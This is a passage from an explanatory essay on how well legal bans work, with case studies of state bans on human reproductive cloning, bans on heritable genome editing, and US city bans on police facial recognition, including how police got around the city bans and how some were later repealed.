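Some states' bans were temporary. California's first ban, from 1997, was due to end in January 2003, but in 2002 the legislature replaced it with one that had no end date. Louisiana let its ban expire in 2003. Rhode Island renewed its ban once, let it lapse in 2010 and passed another in 2013. There were no known attempts at cloning in either state as a result of the lapses. In 2004, the FDA still claimed the power to stop an attempt in Louisiana, but no state law prohibited one.

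### Safety, dignity and the freedom to have children

The safety argument against reproductive cloning has persuaded the most people. Several of Roslin's cloned lambs had abnormalities and died late in pregnancy or soon after birth. A clone also inherits any mutations that the donor's cell has picked up, which might cause early ageing or cancer. Griffin concluded that it would be "grossly unethical" to try the method on women. This argument would weaken if the risks fell. Griffin compared cloning to in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which had become commonplace within about 20 years of the first IVF birth. Even so, the first cloned child would face any risks that the animal experiments had failed to reveal.

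Arguments from dignity would apply even if cloning were safe. Clinton appealed to one when he called each human life unique and "born of a miracle that reaches beyond laboratory science". A secular version holds that parents who order a copy of a particular person treat their child as a product made to specification. But parents have long had children partly for their own purposes, such as continuing a family business, and most people do not think this robs the children of dignity.

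The argument from identity is that a clone would not be fully her own person. Its simplest version fails because identical twins are clones of each other, and each is a separate person. A better version concerns the child's future. Twins grow up together, so neither sees in advance how the other's life turns out. A girl cloned from a dead sister would grow up seeing photographs of someone with her genes and knowing what that person had done, and her parents would have chosen those genes because they missed their first child. That could be a heavy burden, but it would come more from the parents' expectations than from the cloning, and other children face similar expectations.

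Defenders of cloning reply by appealing to reproductive liberty. Most democratic governments let people decide whether and how to have children, and step in only to prevent serious harm. Cloning might be the only way for a man who produces no sperm to have a child who is genetically his. Defenders add that the child would have no grounds for complaint, since without cloning she would never have existed, and a clone's life is presumably worth living. This last argument is too broad, because it would also excuse knowingly conceiving a child with a painful disease, as long as her life was worth living.

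The argument from liberty answers appeals to dignity better than it answers concerns about safety. Appeals to dignity identify nobody whom cloning would harm, but few people think that a wish for a genetic child justifies dozens of miscarriages and deformed newborns. Lawmakers have never had to decide what they would do if cloning became as safe as IVF. President Obama called cloning both "dangerous" and "profoundly wrong" in 2009, and while it remains dangerous, people can support a ban without agreeing that it is profoundly wrong.

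### Greely's puzzle

Henry Greely, a law professor at Stanford University, had expected somebody to try to clone a baby by 2020. In *Human reproductive cloning* (Greely, 2020), he was surprised that nobody had announced a plan to do so since it became feasible, because several people had announced such plans before it was feasible.

Richard Seed, an American physicist, was one of the first to announce plans to clone a person, but he seems to have done nothing. Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, promised a clone within two years and claimed to have started pregnancies, but never announced a birth. The Raëlians, a religious group who believe that aliens told them to clone people, set up a company called Clonaid. The FDA stopped work at Clonaid's laboratory in West Virginia, and the company moved to the Bahamas. In December 2002 it announced the birth of a cloned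 baby named Eve, and by 2004 it claimed 14 clones, but it allowed no independent tests and few people believed it.

Real scientists were finding it very difficult to clone humans and other primates. In 2004 and 2005 Hwang Woo Suk's team in South Korea fraudulently reported cloning human embryos. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team at Oregon Health & Science University used more than 15,000 monkey eggs over the years. In 2013 it cloned human embryos after adding caffeine to the liquid in which they grew, and other laboratories soon repeated the result. Mitalipov wanted stem cells and did not try to start a pregnancy. In January 2018 a team in China reported the first cloned monkeys. About 80 cloned embryos had led to six pregnancies and two live births.

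Nobody could make a suitable embryo before 2013, so the restraint of those years needs little explanation. Greely's question is about the years since, and the law doesn't answer it well. He points out that the bans changed little over those two decades and that many countries never adopted one. The bans were in place both when people were boasting of their plans and after the boasting stopped, so something else must have changed.

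Part of the answer is that the main scientific reason for cloning human embryos had disappeared. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka found a way to return ordinary mouse cells to a state like that of embryonic stem cells, and researchers did the same with human cells a year later. The method needs no eggs or embryos, so most laboratories had little reason to practise the technique that cloning a person would require.

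Demand for cloned children also seems weak. Soon after Dolly's birth, Griffin predicted that human cloning would remain marginal, and noted that Roslin received far fewer letters from the public than calls from reporters. Greely thinks some demand remains, from grieving parents and vain billionaires, but he later said in Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?* that "there is no good reason to make [human] clones." Parents who want their dead child back would get a baby with a different personality. Greely doubts that the public has learned this from experts, but a doctor would have to explain it to any couple who asked.

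The cost would put off many of the rest. A round of IVF yields perhaps 10 to 20 eggs, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). Dolly's birth took 277 eggs, and at that rate a cloner would need about 18 rounds of egg collection. The New Atlantis put the usual payment to an American egg provider at around $5,000 a round, so the eggs alone would cost about $90,000. The cloner would also need 13 surrogate mothers, most of whom would never become pregnant, and any who did would face a high risk of losing the fetus. A billionaire could pay for this but would still have to find a competent team willing to do it.

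Members of such a team would risk their careers. In Ireland, which had no cloning statute in 2004, the Medical Council could take away a doctor's licence for misconduct. In Indiana, a hospital that knowingly lets anyone clone a human being on its premises loses its licence. Scientists who work with human embryos also depend on universities, ethics boards and journals, which could all refuse to deal with them. Seed and the Raëlians had little professional standing to lose, but they also lacked the skill to clone a human being.

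### Whether the bans made a difference

Many places have no ban on human reproductive cloning, which allows a comparison that the polygraph Act did not. If bans were holding back real demand, cloned children should have appeared where cloning was lawful, but none has. Mitalipov's laboratory, the leading team in the world, was in Oregon, which had no law on human cloning, and it still did not try to produce a cloned child. The bans can therefore hardly have reduced the number of cloned children.

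Comparing places in this way could miss some of a ban's effect, because a ban can influence people outside the territory it covers. A British embryologist who cloned a child in a country without a ban would still return to colleagues who regarded it as a crime. The FDA's letter covered Oregon as well as states with their own bans. The many bans may also have helped convince scientists everywhere that cloning a child was unacceptable, although scientists' own revulsion helped produce the bans.

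If many people wanted clones, a ban on cloning would probably not stop clinics elsewhere from selling the procedure, as has happened with three-person IVF. In that technique, which requires much the same skill as cloning, a doctor moves the nucleus of a mother's egg into a donor's egg so that the child will not inherit certain diseases. The United States prohibits it. In November 2026 Emma McDonald Kennedy, writing for the Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of such methods, summarised an investigation by the medical news site STAT. It found that clinics in countries without regulation now routinely sell the procedure to foreign patients.

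Meanwhile, animal cloning has continued. Castro (2026), in *The researchers who achieved Chile’s first cloned horse*, reports that a clone of a polo pony was born in September 2026. The two scientists who led the work said that cloning humans would not be complicated and that "the only limitation is ethical". They may be overconfident, since a cow they cloned in 2008 died at three months. Yeung (2026), in *What’s horned, fluffy, and ethically dubious?*, reports that scientists in Tibet are cloning yaks. But Dushyanthen (2026), in *30 years since Dolly the sheep was born*, still describes nuclear transfer as inefficient and costly, and none of these reports mentions an attempt to clone a human.

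Weak demand is probably the main reason there are no cloned babies, and the bans probably contributed only a little. Low success rates and professional disapproval discouraged the few people who might have been interested. The bans did give the authorities clear grounds to act against anyone who tried. But the absence of cloned babies is poor evidence that a ban can stop something people want, and the same caution applies to other technologies that nobody has built.

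### Gene-edited babies

Heritable genome editing, which means editing the genes of an embryo meant for birth, is a harder test because people want to do it. Scientists can use CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, to change a gene in an embryo a few hours after fertilisation. The change then passes to the child's descendants, so in principle it could remove a disease from a family for good.

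Bans on heritable genome editing are common. Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, surveyed 106 countries and found that 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions. No country explicitly permitted it, and they found no prohibition in the remaining 31.

At least one scientist has gone ahead anyway. In 2018 He Jiankui announced in China that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a third child followed. Nothing comparable has happened in human cloning. A court convicted He of illegal medical practice, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000 at the time. Greely thought the sentence might deter imitators, or only make them "more careful about where and how they operate".

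The United States effectively bans gene-edited babies, though no statute directly forbids them. For about a decade, Congress has added roughly 100 words to its annual spending bills that stop the FDA from considering any proposal for a clinical study with edited embryos, and nobody may lawfully start such a pregnancy without the agency's approval. Ben Hurlbut, an Arizona State University scholar, told Undark that the provision had "held a line" while discussion continued.

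Several companies began to push against that line in 2025. Two of them, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, soon shut down because of money problems and internal conflict, according to a WIRED report republished in part by the Center for Genetics and Society. Neither blamed the law, although investors may have been wary of a product that nobody could legally sell in the United States. A third company, Preventive, is still working, and its investors include Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, has started another, Origin Genomics, which is testing its method on cells in New York and aims to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

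Some of these people have considered working abroad. *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, cites a Bloomberg report that Bootstrap Bio might start pregnancies in Honduras in 2026 or 2027. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive was considering the United Arab Emirates. Max Berry, a biotechnology entrepreneur, estimated at a California conference in June 2025 that a well-funded team could implant edited embryos overseas within 12 to 24 months.

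Organisations in the established gene therapy industry want a longer wait. In May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) announced that three of them wanted a 10-year worldwide ban. They repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), after news of the companies' plans. The organisations represent companies that treat patients with gene therapies, and a scandal over edited babies could hurt their business, but their safety concerns are real. Editing often changes some of an embryo's cells and not others, and a doctor can test only a few cells without destroying the embryo, so a clean result does not show that the rest are sound.

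Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, add that there is little medical need for it. A couple who risk passing on a disease can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing would help only couples whose embryos all inherit the disease. According to a 2019 analysis that Undark cites, such couples probably account for fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. If that were the whole market, heritable editing might stay as rare as cloning. But Berry told his audience that its real use was enhancement, and that nearly everybody in the room wanted a smarter baby. Most experts doubt that editing could deliver one, because intelligence depends on a great many genes. Still, a smarter baby, unlike a clone, is something many parents might pay for.

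Scientists' own restraint is also weakening. In 2026 a Columbia University team led by Dieter Egli reported editing human embryos with a more precise tool, with no plan to start a pregnancy. In Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*, Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher in San Diego, said that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited such work in American university laboratories and that the team may have broken it. Egli replied that the experiment had shown the method to be toxic to embryos, and that nobody could justify that risk without a medical need.

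Origin Genomics has promised to work only in the United States and to follow US rules. The 100-word restriction on the FDA therefore binds the company fully, but only for as long as Congress keeps including it in each year's spending bill.

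## City bans on police facial recognition and the ways around them

Many police forces were already using facial recognition when San Francisco barred its own departments from it in 2019, whereas hardly anyone able to clone a child wanted to do it. The city bans that followed therefore had to stop something that officers wanted to do. They also bind mainly a city's own staff, who work every day with county, state and federal agencies that can still use the software.

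### From a photograph to an arrest

A face search begins with a "probe image", such as a still from a shop's security camera. Software measures the face and compares it with a database of photographs. Pennsylvania's state system, JNET, holds driving licence and prison photographs, while the company Clearview AI has collected billions of images from social media and other websites. The software returns a list of candidates, sometimes dozens, ranked by similarity, or no match. An officer or analyst then decides whether any of them is the person in the picture.

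MacMillan (2024), who investigated these searches for the Washington Post, reports that the authorities treat a match as a lead, not proof of guilt. Police are meant to back it up with other evidence. In one Austin robbery case, prosecutors wrote that the man a search had identified had the same hand tattoo as the robber and had worn the same clothes in an online video. He said he was innocent.

The method can go wrong in several ways. If the culprit's photograph is not in the database, every candidate is innocent. The software also picks people because they look like the culprit, so an officer or witness who compares the two pictures may easily accept a wrong match. And, as with polygraph screening, even a tiny error rate can flag many innocent people across millions of comparisons. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons, a search of ten million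 photographs would return about ten innocent people.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a test of many companies' algorithms in December 2019, according to ID Tech Wire. Supporters of the bans cite its finding that the tools were less accurate for people of colour. Defenders of police searches cite the leading algorithms' accuracy of more than 99% on high-quality images, a result that Biometric Update's *Facial biometrics rules passed for Pittsburgh police use* repeats from The Detroit News. Both can be true because the best and worst products differed widely. Algorithms have improved since then, and the best now rarely fail on a clear, front-facing photograph. But a still from a shop camera may be dark, blurred or taken from above, and even with better software, an officer can choose the wrong candidate.

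By May 2024 at least seven innocent Americans, six of them Black, had sued over arrests in which facial recognition played a part. Three of the six were arrested in Michigan, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher, because police rarely mention face searches in their reports and people cannot sue over a search they never learn of.

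The first known wrongful arrest based on a false facial recognition match, in Detroit, became public in June 2020, a month after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. Austin and Boston adopted bans the same June, Austin's in a resolution that also restricted tear gas and chokeholds. Pittsburgh and Portland, Oregon, followed in September.

### The case for a ban and the case for rules

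Supporters of a ban also have objections that do not depend on the technology's errors. Crockford and Falcon-Morano (2020), arguing on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts in *Proposed Ordinance Banning Face Surveillance in the City of Boston*, called the technology "dystopian, biased, anti-democratic". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that because a face cannot be left at home or replaced like a stolen identity card, the technology lets governments secretly track where people go and whom they meet. On a campaign page supporting Portland's ban, EFF argued that this tracking would violate privacy even if the software "someday functions flawlessly".

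The philosopher Evan Selinger and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog have argued since 2018 that rules would not be enough, because the cameras and the databases of named faces already exist and officials would keep finding new uses for them.

Police departments object that bans take away a useful tool. The Dallas Police Department told its city council in 2024 that Clearview would provide leads on violent crimes, help identify dead or incapacitated people and close cases faster. Some places have kept the technology but limited its use. Detroit restricted searches to violent crimes after a wrongful arrest. Utah began to require a case number, a statement of need and a supervisor's approval for each request, and its system now returns only the top match or none.

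Others doubt there is much privacy to protect. Meredith Serra of the residents' group Stop Crime SF told a San Francisco hearing that nobody could reasonably expect privacy in public when phones and cameras were everywhere, KQED reported. The Oregon Bankers Association asked Portland to let banks use the technology to give police evidence of robberies.

If the main harm of facial recognition is wrongful arrest, accurate algorithms and careful review could eventually make a ban unnecessary, but if it is surveillance, greater accuracy makes the harm worse, because the system can follow more people with fewer mistakes. A search to identify one robber does little to track the public, so Laperruque prefers a warrant rule that would let most such searches go ahead. Such a rule works only if police obey it, and the record of the bans gives some evidence on whether they would.

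### How five cities worded their measures

The cities differ most in what an officer may do with a match from someone else's software.

| City | Asking another agency to run a search | A match that arrives without a request |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco (2019) | Forbidden | No violation if the department logs it |
| Boston (2020) | Forbidden | Police may use it if it concerns a specific crime |
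| Pittsburgh (2020) | Allowed if a government body runs the system | Allowed on the same condition |
| Austin (2020) | Forbidden, except for an imminent threat | Needs the City Manager's approval and a public report |
| Portland (2020) | Forbidden | Staff must stop using it and report it |

The San Francisco Administrative Code bars facial recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device", and information obtained from it. The code also implies that a department may not ask outsiders for a match, because it excuses an outside match only if the department did not request it. The police department has accepted that it may not ask, although the quoted words, read literally, might not cover another agency's computer.

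Boston's bill at first let police use any face match related to a specific crime. A committee then limited this to matches the city had not produced or requested, according to Boston City Council's *Report of Committee Chair* (2020). The committee had heard that Boston's police did not use facial recognition because it was too unreliable, so the ban probably stopped few searches at first. It could still matter later, because the police wanted to upgrade BriefCam, a video program with a facial recognition feature, though they said they could switch the feature off.

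Pittsburgh's measure lost most of its force before it passed. As introduced, Pittsburgh City Council's *Ordinance amending and supplementing the Pittsburgh Code of Ordinances* (2020) required the council's approval for any use of the technology, including the use of another body's results. The council could approve only a technology that posed "no risk to the civil rights and liberties of residents", which almost no police tool could meet. The version that passed exempts databases and programs that other government bodies run.

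That exemption covers JNET. PublicSource, a local newsroom, found court records showing that Pittsburgh police used JNET in June 2020 to identify a suspect in crimes linked to a protest, although the force's policy said it did not use facial recognition software. Councilman Ricky Burgess voted for the bill but called it "a Pinocchio bill" because it did not restrict this practice. The public safety director may also authorise the technology for up to 90 days in an emergency. Pittsburgh therefore has a licensing scheme with a large exemption, although it often appears on lists of cities with bans.

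Austin City Council's *Resolution No. 20200611-095* (2020) covers both facial recognition technology and information obtained from it. Its exception for an imminent threat requires the City Manager's approval and a prompt report to the council and the public. But the resolution is a statement of policy that the City Manager must carry out, and it gives residents no right to sue.

Portland's rules for its own staff are the strictest of the five. The City of Portland's *Prohibit the acquisition and use of Face Recognition Technologies by City bureaus* bars staff from requesting a match, knowingly using one or directing an outsider to run a search for them. If they receive a match by accident, they must stop using it as soon as they learn where it came from. The bureau then has 60 days to report the source of the match and the steps it has taken to prevent a repeat at a public council meeting.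 The ban is a moratorium with no set end date, lasting until the city adopts a broader privacy framework that deals with facial recognition.

### Portland's ban for businesses

On the same day, Portland also restricted private companies' use of facial recognition. *Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities* covers "places of public accommodation", meaning businesses that serve the public, such as shops, hotels and restaurants. It does not cover private homes or genuine private clubs. A business may still use the technology where another law requires it, and people may unlock their own phones with their faces.

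An injured person can sue for the harm suffered or for $1,000 per day of the violation, whichever is greater. A shop that scanned its customers for 30 days could owe one of them $30,000.

Amazon, which had never lobbied the city before, spent $12,000 fighting the rule. The Portland Business Alliance wanted exemptions for airlines, banks, hotels, retailers, concert venues and amusement parks, which would have left little of the ban. Supporters of the ban argued that private scanning also matters to policing, because a shop can scan its customers and give the police a name.

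### How police got around the bans

The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans*, an early 2021 investigation, covered 17 local bans. In six of the cities, officials said the rules still let police obtain information from facial recognition. The six were Pittsburgh, Boston, Alameda in California, Madison in Wisconsin, and Northampton and Easthampton in Massachusetts.

The officials described different gaps in their cities' bans. Madison's police said they could use matches from businesses, while Easthampton's said they could use matches from other police agencies but not from businesses. Northampton's police chief thought both were allowed, but an ACLU lawyer, Chad Marlow, replied that the city's law contained no such exemption and that police could not even spend staff time on facial recognition. Officials in the six cities described what they thought police could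 do, but their accounts don't establish how often police did it.

San Francisco was not among the six, but its police had already received a match in 2020, after sending other agencies a bulletin with a photograph of a man suspected of firing a gun. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a partnership of federal, state and local agencies, ran a face search and sent back a name. The police said they had not asked for the search and that several officers had already recognised the man. Mike Sena, the centre's director, said it runs a search whenever it gets an identification request and would not withhold a lead to a murder suspect.

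Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney, told the Post that officers commonly sent out bulletins hoping for such replies. A police spokesman called this "an outlandish conspiracy theory". The dispute is hard to settle because a bulletin meant to prompt a search looks the same as one meant only to request help.

MacMillan found more direct requests in San Francisco, where police had reported to the city's supervisors that officers asked outside agencies for at least five face searches after the ban took effect. The searches concerned robbery, assault and stabbing suspects in 2020 and 2021, and none produced a match. The police spokesman accepted that the requests broke the ordinance and said the department had not authorised them.

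Austin officers received the results of at least 13 searches from police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away that used Clearview. The documents show that Austin officers asked for six of these searches between May 2022 and January 2024, but not whether they asked for the other seven. One Leander officer ran most of the searches and became known among Austin detectives, one of whom wrote to him that the robbery unit had recommended him. Some of the searches appeared to find the right person, and one man was later charged with aggravated assault.

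These numbers are small compared with ordinary police use. The Los Angeles Police Department, which had no ban, made 29,817 face searches between November 2009 and September 2020, or about 2,700 a year. San Francisco has roughly a fifth as many residents, so at the same rate its police would have made more than 500 a year. Even if its officers made 20 requests for every one the department reported, the total would be about 100 over four years. The ban therefore probably reduced the number of searches, though this comparison leaves out bulletins and the two cities may differ in other ways.

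### What happened to the officers and the bans

San Francisco's city government imposed no penalty on the police department. Internal investigators examined all five requests, but the department would not tell the Post whether it had disciplined anyone. Brian Hofer, who runs the watchdog group Secure Justice, said the police had repeatedly violated the ban and that stronger consequences were needed. Austin's police opened a review and said neither the department nor the city had authorised the searches.

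Clearview's rules forbid customers from sharing access to its software. In 2023 the company told them it would restrict the export of results, partly because sharing could hurt its business. But the Leander officer could still paste images into an email, and seems to have done so several times after the announcement.

Neither city repealed its ban in response. Austin's council instead passed the TRUST Act in 2026, which sets up a framework for the city's use of surveillance technology. The council gave departments 270 days to write policies, up from the 180 first proposed, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council passes TRUST Act to create framework*.

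San Francisco has shifted towards allowing more police surveillance in general, as *How SF Went From Restricting Police Surveillance to Expanding It* (Sturm, 2026) describes. In July 2026 the supervisors were due to consider a large bill with a provision that would further reduce oversight of surveillance technology, according to *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* (Bultman, 2026). Voters loosened the licensing rules in 2024 but left the ban on facial recognition in the code. Still, a city that wants its police to have more cameras and drones is unlikely to punish them for asking a neighbouring police force to run a facial recognition search.

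### Why a city cannot bind federal agents

A city council has no power over the state police or federal agencies. In 1819 the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing a national bank, and courts have since held that states may not control the federal government's operations. A city gets its powers from its state, so it cannot control them either.

Portland's council knew that its bans did not cover every public agency. Its ban on private use leaves out federal, state and county agencies, and its ordinance for city staff directs officials to work with the county, the schools and the transit agency so that residents do not develop "a false sense of security".

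City bans on police facial recognition do not stop federal immigration agents from using it. Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025) reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had brought face scanning from the border to city streets. Agents use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to photograph a person they meet and search several government databases. Early in 2026 the Department of Homeland Security sent thousands of agents to Minnesota, where they used the app, according to *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026). Minneapolis, which has banned its own police from using facial recognition, was at the centre of the campaign. The city estimated that the whole operation led to 4,000 arrests.

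The federal government also plans to give this kind of tool to local police. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that potentially more than a thousand agencies would get an app to check people's immigration status. Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026) put the number at over 1,200 departments in 32 states. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reported that some already had access by June.

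If an officer in a city with a ban were given the federal app, the ban's wording could determine whether he was allowed to use it. Boston's ban covers any system that a city official uses, whoever owns it. San Francisco's refers to "City-issued" software and devices, and a federal app is not city-issued. In either city, an officer assigned to a federal task force could also argue that he was working for the federal government at the time.

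### How to write a stronger ban

EFF compared 17 local bans three years after San Francisco's and picked out the features it thought most effective. It recommends defining facial recognition broadly, to include software that reads emotions or personal traits from a face as well as software that identifies people. To prevent workarounds, it mainly advises forbidding information from facial recognition whatever its source, as Berkeley does. It says staff who receive a match by accident should generally delete it promptly and record what happened in a public report. EFF opposes letting police use matches from other agencies, and found that 12 of the 17 bans did not allow it. New Orleans, which has since loosened its ban, had forbidden matches generated "with the knowledge of" a city official, which went further than Boston's rule against requesting them.

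This advice would have closed the gaps in Pittsburgh and Boston. It would not have stopped the known requests in San Francisco and Austin, where the rules already covered information from outside searches. Those cities mainly lacked a way to catch officers who broke the rules and consequences that would deter them.

EFF's proposals on enforcement address that problem more directly. It wants any resident to be able to sue, as in Oakland and Boston, without having to show that police searched for their own face. San Francisco's narrower right to sue does little about requests to outside agencies. Someone whose photograph an officer sent to Daly City may never find out, and a department probably can't use its 30-day grace period to correct a search that has already happened. EFF also wants courts to be able to award damages and lawyers' fees, and cities to protect whistleblowers and discipline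 staff who break the rules.

San Francisco's known violations came to light because police had to list their use of surveillance technology in an annual report, and Austin's through emails obtained from public records requests and confidential sources. A duty to report is therefore very useful, but it works only if officers put their requests in writing and the department reports them honestly.

EFF's last proposal is to keep evidence collected in violation of a ban out of court, as Minneapolis does. Boston's version applies only to proceedings before the city's own bodies, not to criminal trials. Even a rule that covered criminal trials would often fail, because prosecutors present what police found by following up the face match, such as a tattoo or a witness, rather than the match itself. A defendant can challenge that evidence only if he knows that a facial recognition search led to it,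 and in most places prosecutors do not have to tell him.

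## Facial recognition bans that were repealed, replaced or left to expire

San Francisco and Austin kept their bans after police broke them, but New Orleans repealed its ban, Virginia replaced one with a set of rules, and California let one expire on the date set in the law.

### Ban and repeal in New Orleans

In November 2020 The Lens, a local newsroom, revealed that New Orleans police had been getting facial recognition searches from the FBI and the Louisiana State Police, although the city had for years denied using the technology. A month later the city council voted six to one to ban it. The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition* (2020) reports that the ban also covered predictive policing software, devices that imitate phone masts to intercept calls, and software that tracks people by traits such as clothing. The police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, told the council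 that he had not known his officers had access to facial recognition searches.

The ban took effect at the end of December 2020, while killings were rising. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) reported that there were 67% more homicide reports in the previous two years than in the two years before that. Ferguson said the police needed technology to solve these crimes, and Mayor LaToya Cantrell agreed. On 21 July 2022 the council voted four to two to let police request face searches in violent crime investigations, according to Police Magazine's *New Orleans Council Approves Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2022).

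The rise in killings was weak evidence against the ban, because part of the rise came before the ban and homicides also rose in many American cities that had never restricted the technology. In *ACLU Louisiana Issues Statement After New Orleans City Council Reverses Surveillance*, the ACLU of Louisiana said the police and the ordinance's sponsors had admitted they had no evidence that face searches would reduce violence. But a council facing that many murders was unlikely to wait for proof before giving detectives a tool they had asked for.

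Two weeks after the repeal, the council added conditions. According to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022), the main condition in the draft was that a judge or magistrate approve each request, but the criminal court judges objected that nobody had explained to them how the technology worked. The council dropped the requirement and asked the police for quarterly reports instead. It also barred searches in investigations of abortion or of consensual sex between adults. Because the council had already restored the technology, the police could still use it after the judges declined to take part.

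### Project NOLA's live cameras

Under the 2022 rules, a detective sends a still image to a state centre in Baton Rouge, where examiners compare it with a database and return a match only if at least two agree. Investigators complained that this was slow and often produced nothing. City records showed that it led to one arrest between October 2022 and the spring of 2025, according to The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025).

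Officers meanwhile had a faster source in Project NOLA, a nonprofit that former police officer Bryan Lagarde founded in 2009. It collects video from about 5,000 cameras on homes, bars, churches and other private premises. By early 2023 it had added facial recognition to some of them, and about 200 cameras now have it. For two years, when the software matched someone to a watch list, it sent their name and location to an app on officers' phones. NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* reports that the lists held about 250 people in December 2025. Some were wanted by the authorities, and Lagarde had added others himself because he thought they were involved in serious crime.

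In 2024, a detective sent Lagarde still images of a man who had snatched a phone. Lagarde searched his recordings for the man's clothing, found clearer footage of his face, and used facial recognition to get a possible name. The detective matched the name to social media photographs showing the same tattoos and obtained an arrest warrant. Lagarde then put the man on the watch list, and a few days later a camera in the French Quarter detected him and alerted the police. In their report, the police credited Lagarde with helping to identify the suspect but did not mention facial recognition.

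Project NOLA claimed at least 34 arrests by this method. None of the cases that The Washington Post identified appeared in the police department's reports to the council, and at least four people faced only nonviolent charges. The practice was secret enough that in January 2025 Laperruque, who works on surveillance at the Center for Democracy & Technology, wrote that there were no documented cases of American police scanning crowds in this way.

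Some officials thought the arrangement was legal because the police did not own the cameras or have a contract with Lagarde. Jason Williams, the district attorney, compared a tip from Lagarde to a call from a neighbour who sees a crime through her window. Williams had led the campaign for the 2020 ban when he was a councillor. His comparison fits an unprompted tip, but police reports and emails show that officers often went to Lagarde for help.

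### The pause and what followed it

In April 2025, after the newspaper had begun asking for records, Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick told Project NOLA to turn off the alerts until she was sure they were lawful. She supported live facial recognition but wanted the city to run it. According to *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025), an ordinance proposed by two council members would have authorised the police to keep using Project NOLA's system. One of the two, Oliver Thomas, withdrew it that August while running for mayor. His campaign wanted further study, including of a new state law on immigration enforcement, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*.

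Concerns about immigration also stalled the plan for a city-run network. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told NPR that no city ordinance could protect residents if the state or federal government took over a system the city had built. Lagarde said the private network still runs searches for state and federal agencies, regardless of the city's rules.

The pause changed what officers did, at least for a time. Project NOLA said police requests for its video fell by nearly 80% after May 2025, when supervisors allegedly warned officers they could face discipline, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans crime camera network limits police over video release policy*. The group wanted to restore its partnership with the police, so it had a reason to show how much they were missing. If the figure is roughly right, the threat of discipline changed officers' behavior more in months than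 three years of reporting requirements had.

It did not stop everyone. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, April 2026) describes emails that a privacy researcher, Matthew Wollenweber, obtained through public records requests. They show officers still sending Lagarde photographs of suspects in November 2025. In one, Lagarde tells a detective that he has reactivated her account. Wollenweber filed a complaint, which the department dismissed on the ground that sending a photograph to Project NOLA was not a "use" of facial recognition. Stanley, who works for the ACLU, infers that the practice continued into 2026, but the department had released no emails dated after November 2025.

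The 2022 rules still applied in December 2025, when Project NOLA reopened its camera network to the police with live alerts switched off, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans police, LFR alerts still suspended*. Lagarde said his staff kept sending the police "unsolicited" tips about people his cameras had spotted. The council had not legalised live scanning or stopped the police from benefiting from it.

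### Virginia exchanges a ban for rules

Virginia's 2021 law barred local police from buying or using facial recognition unless the legislature expressly authorised it. The ban took effect that July. Within a year the legislature had passed an authorisation, sponsored by State Senator Scott Surovell, which took effect in July 2022. Lawmakers changed course before anyone could have measured the ban's effects. Reuters linked the retreat from bans in several places to rising crime and heavier lobbying by the technology's developers.

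The new law lets police search for a person they reasonably suspect of a crime, and for victims, missing people and the unidentified dead. The software must score at least 98% for correct matches in federal testing. A match cannot serve as probable cause for an arrest, and police may not use the technology to follow someone through public places in real time. An operator who breaks the rules commits a misdemeanour, a penalty that neither San Francisco nor New Orleans had.

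Virginia's rules also lack several limits that other states have. According to Laperruque's comparison, they do not restrict searches to serious crimes, require a warrant, or require prosecutors to tell defendants about a search. A detective can run a shoplifter's photograph with only her department's approval, and the shoplifter may never find out. When Virginia replaced its ban with these rules, it kept the prohibition on live tracking but dropped most of the restraint on ordinary searches.

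### Two moratoriums with opposite defaults

California's moratorium was narrower than either of these bans, since it covered only facial recognition on police body cameras. It began in 2020 and was set to expire in January 2023. A bill to make it permanent failed in the state senate in 2022, so it lapsed without a vote to repeal it. New Orleans' councillors, by contrast, had to go on record as restoring a controversial technology.

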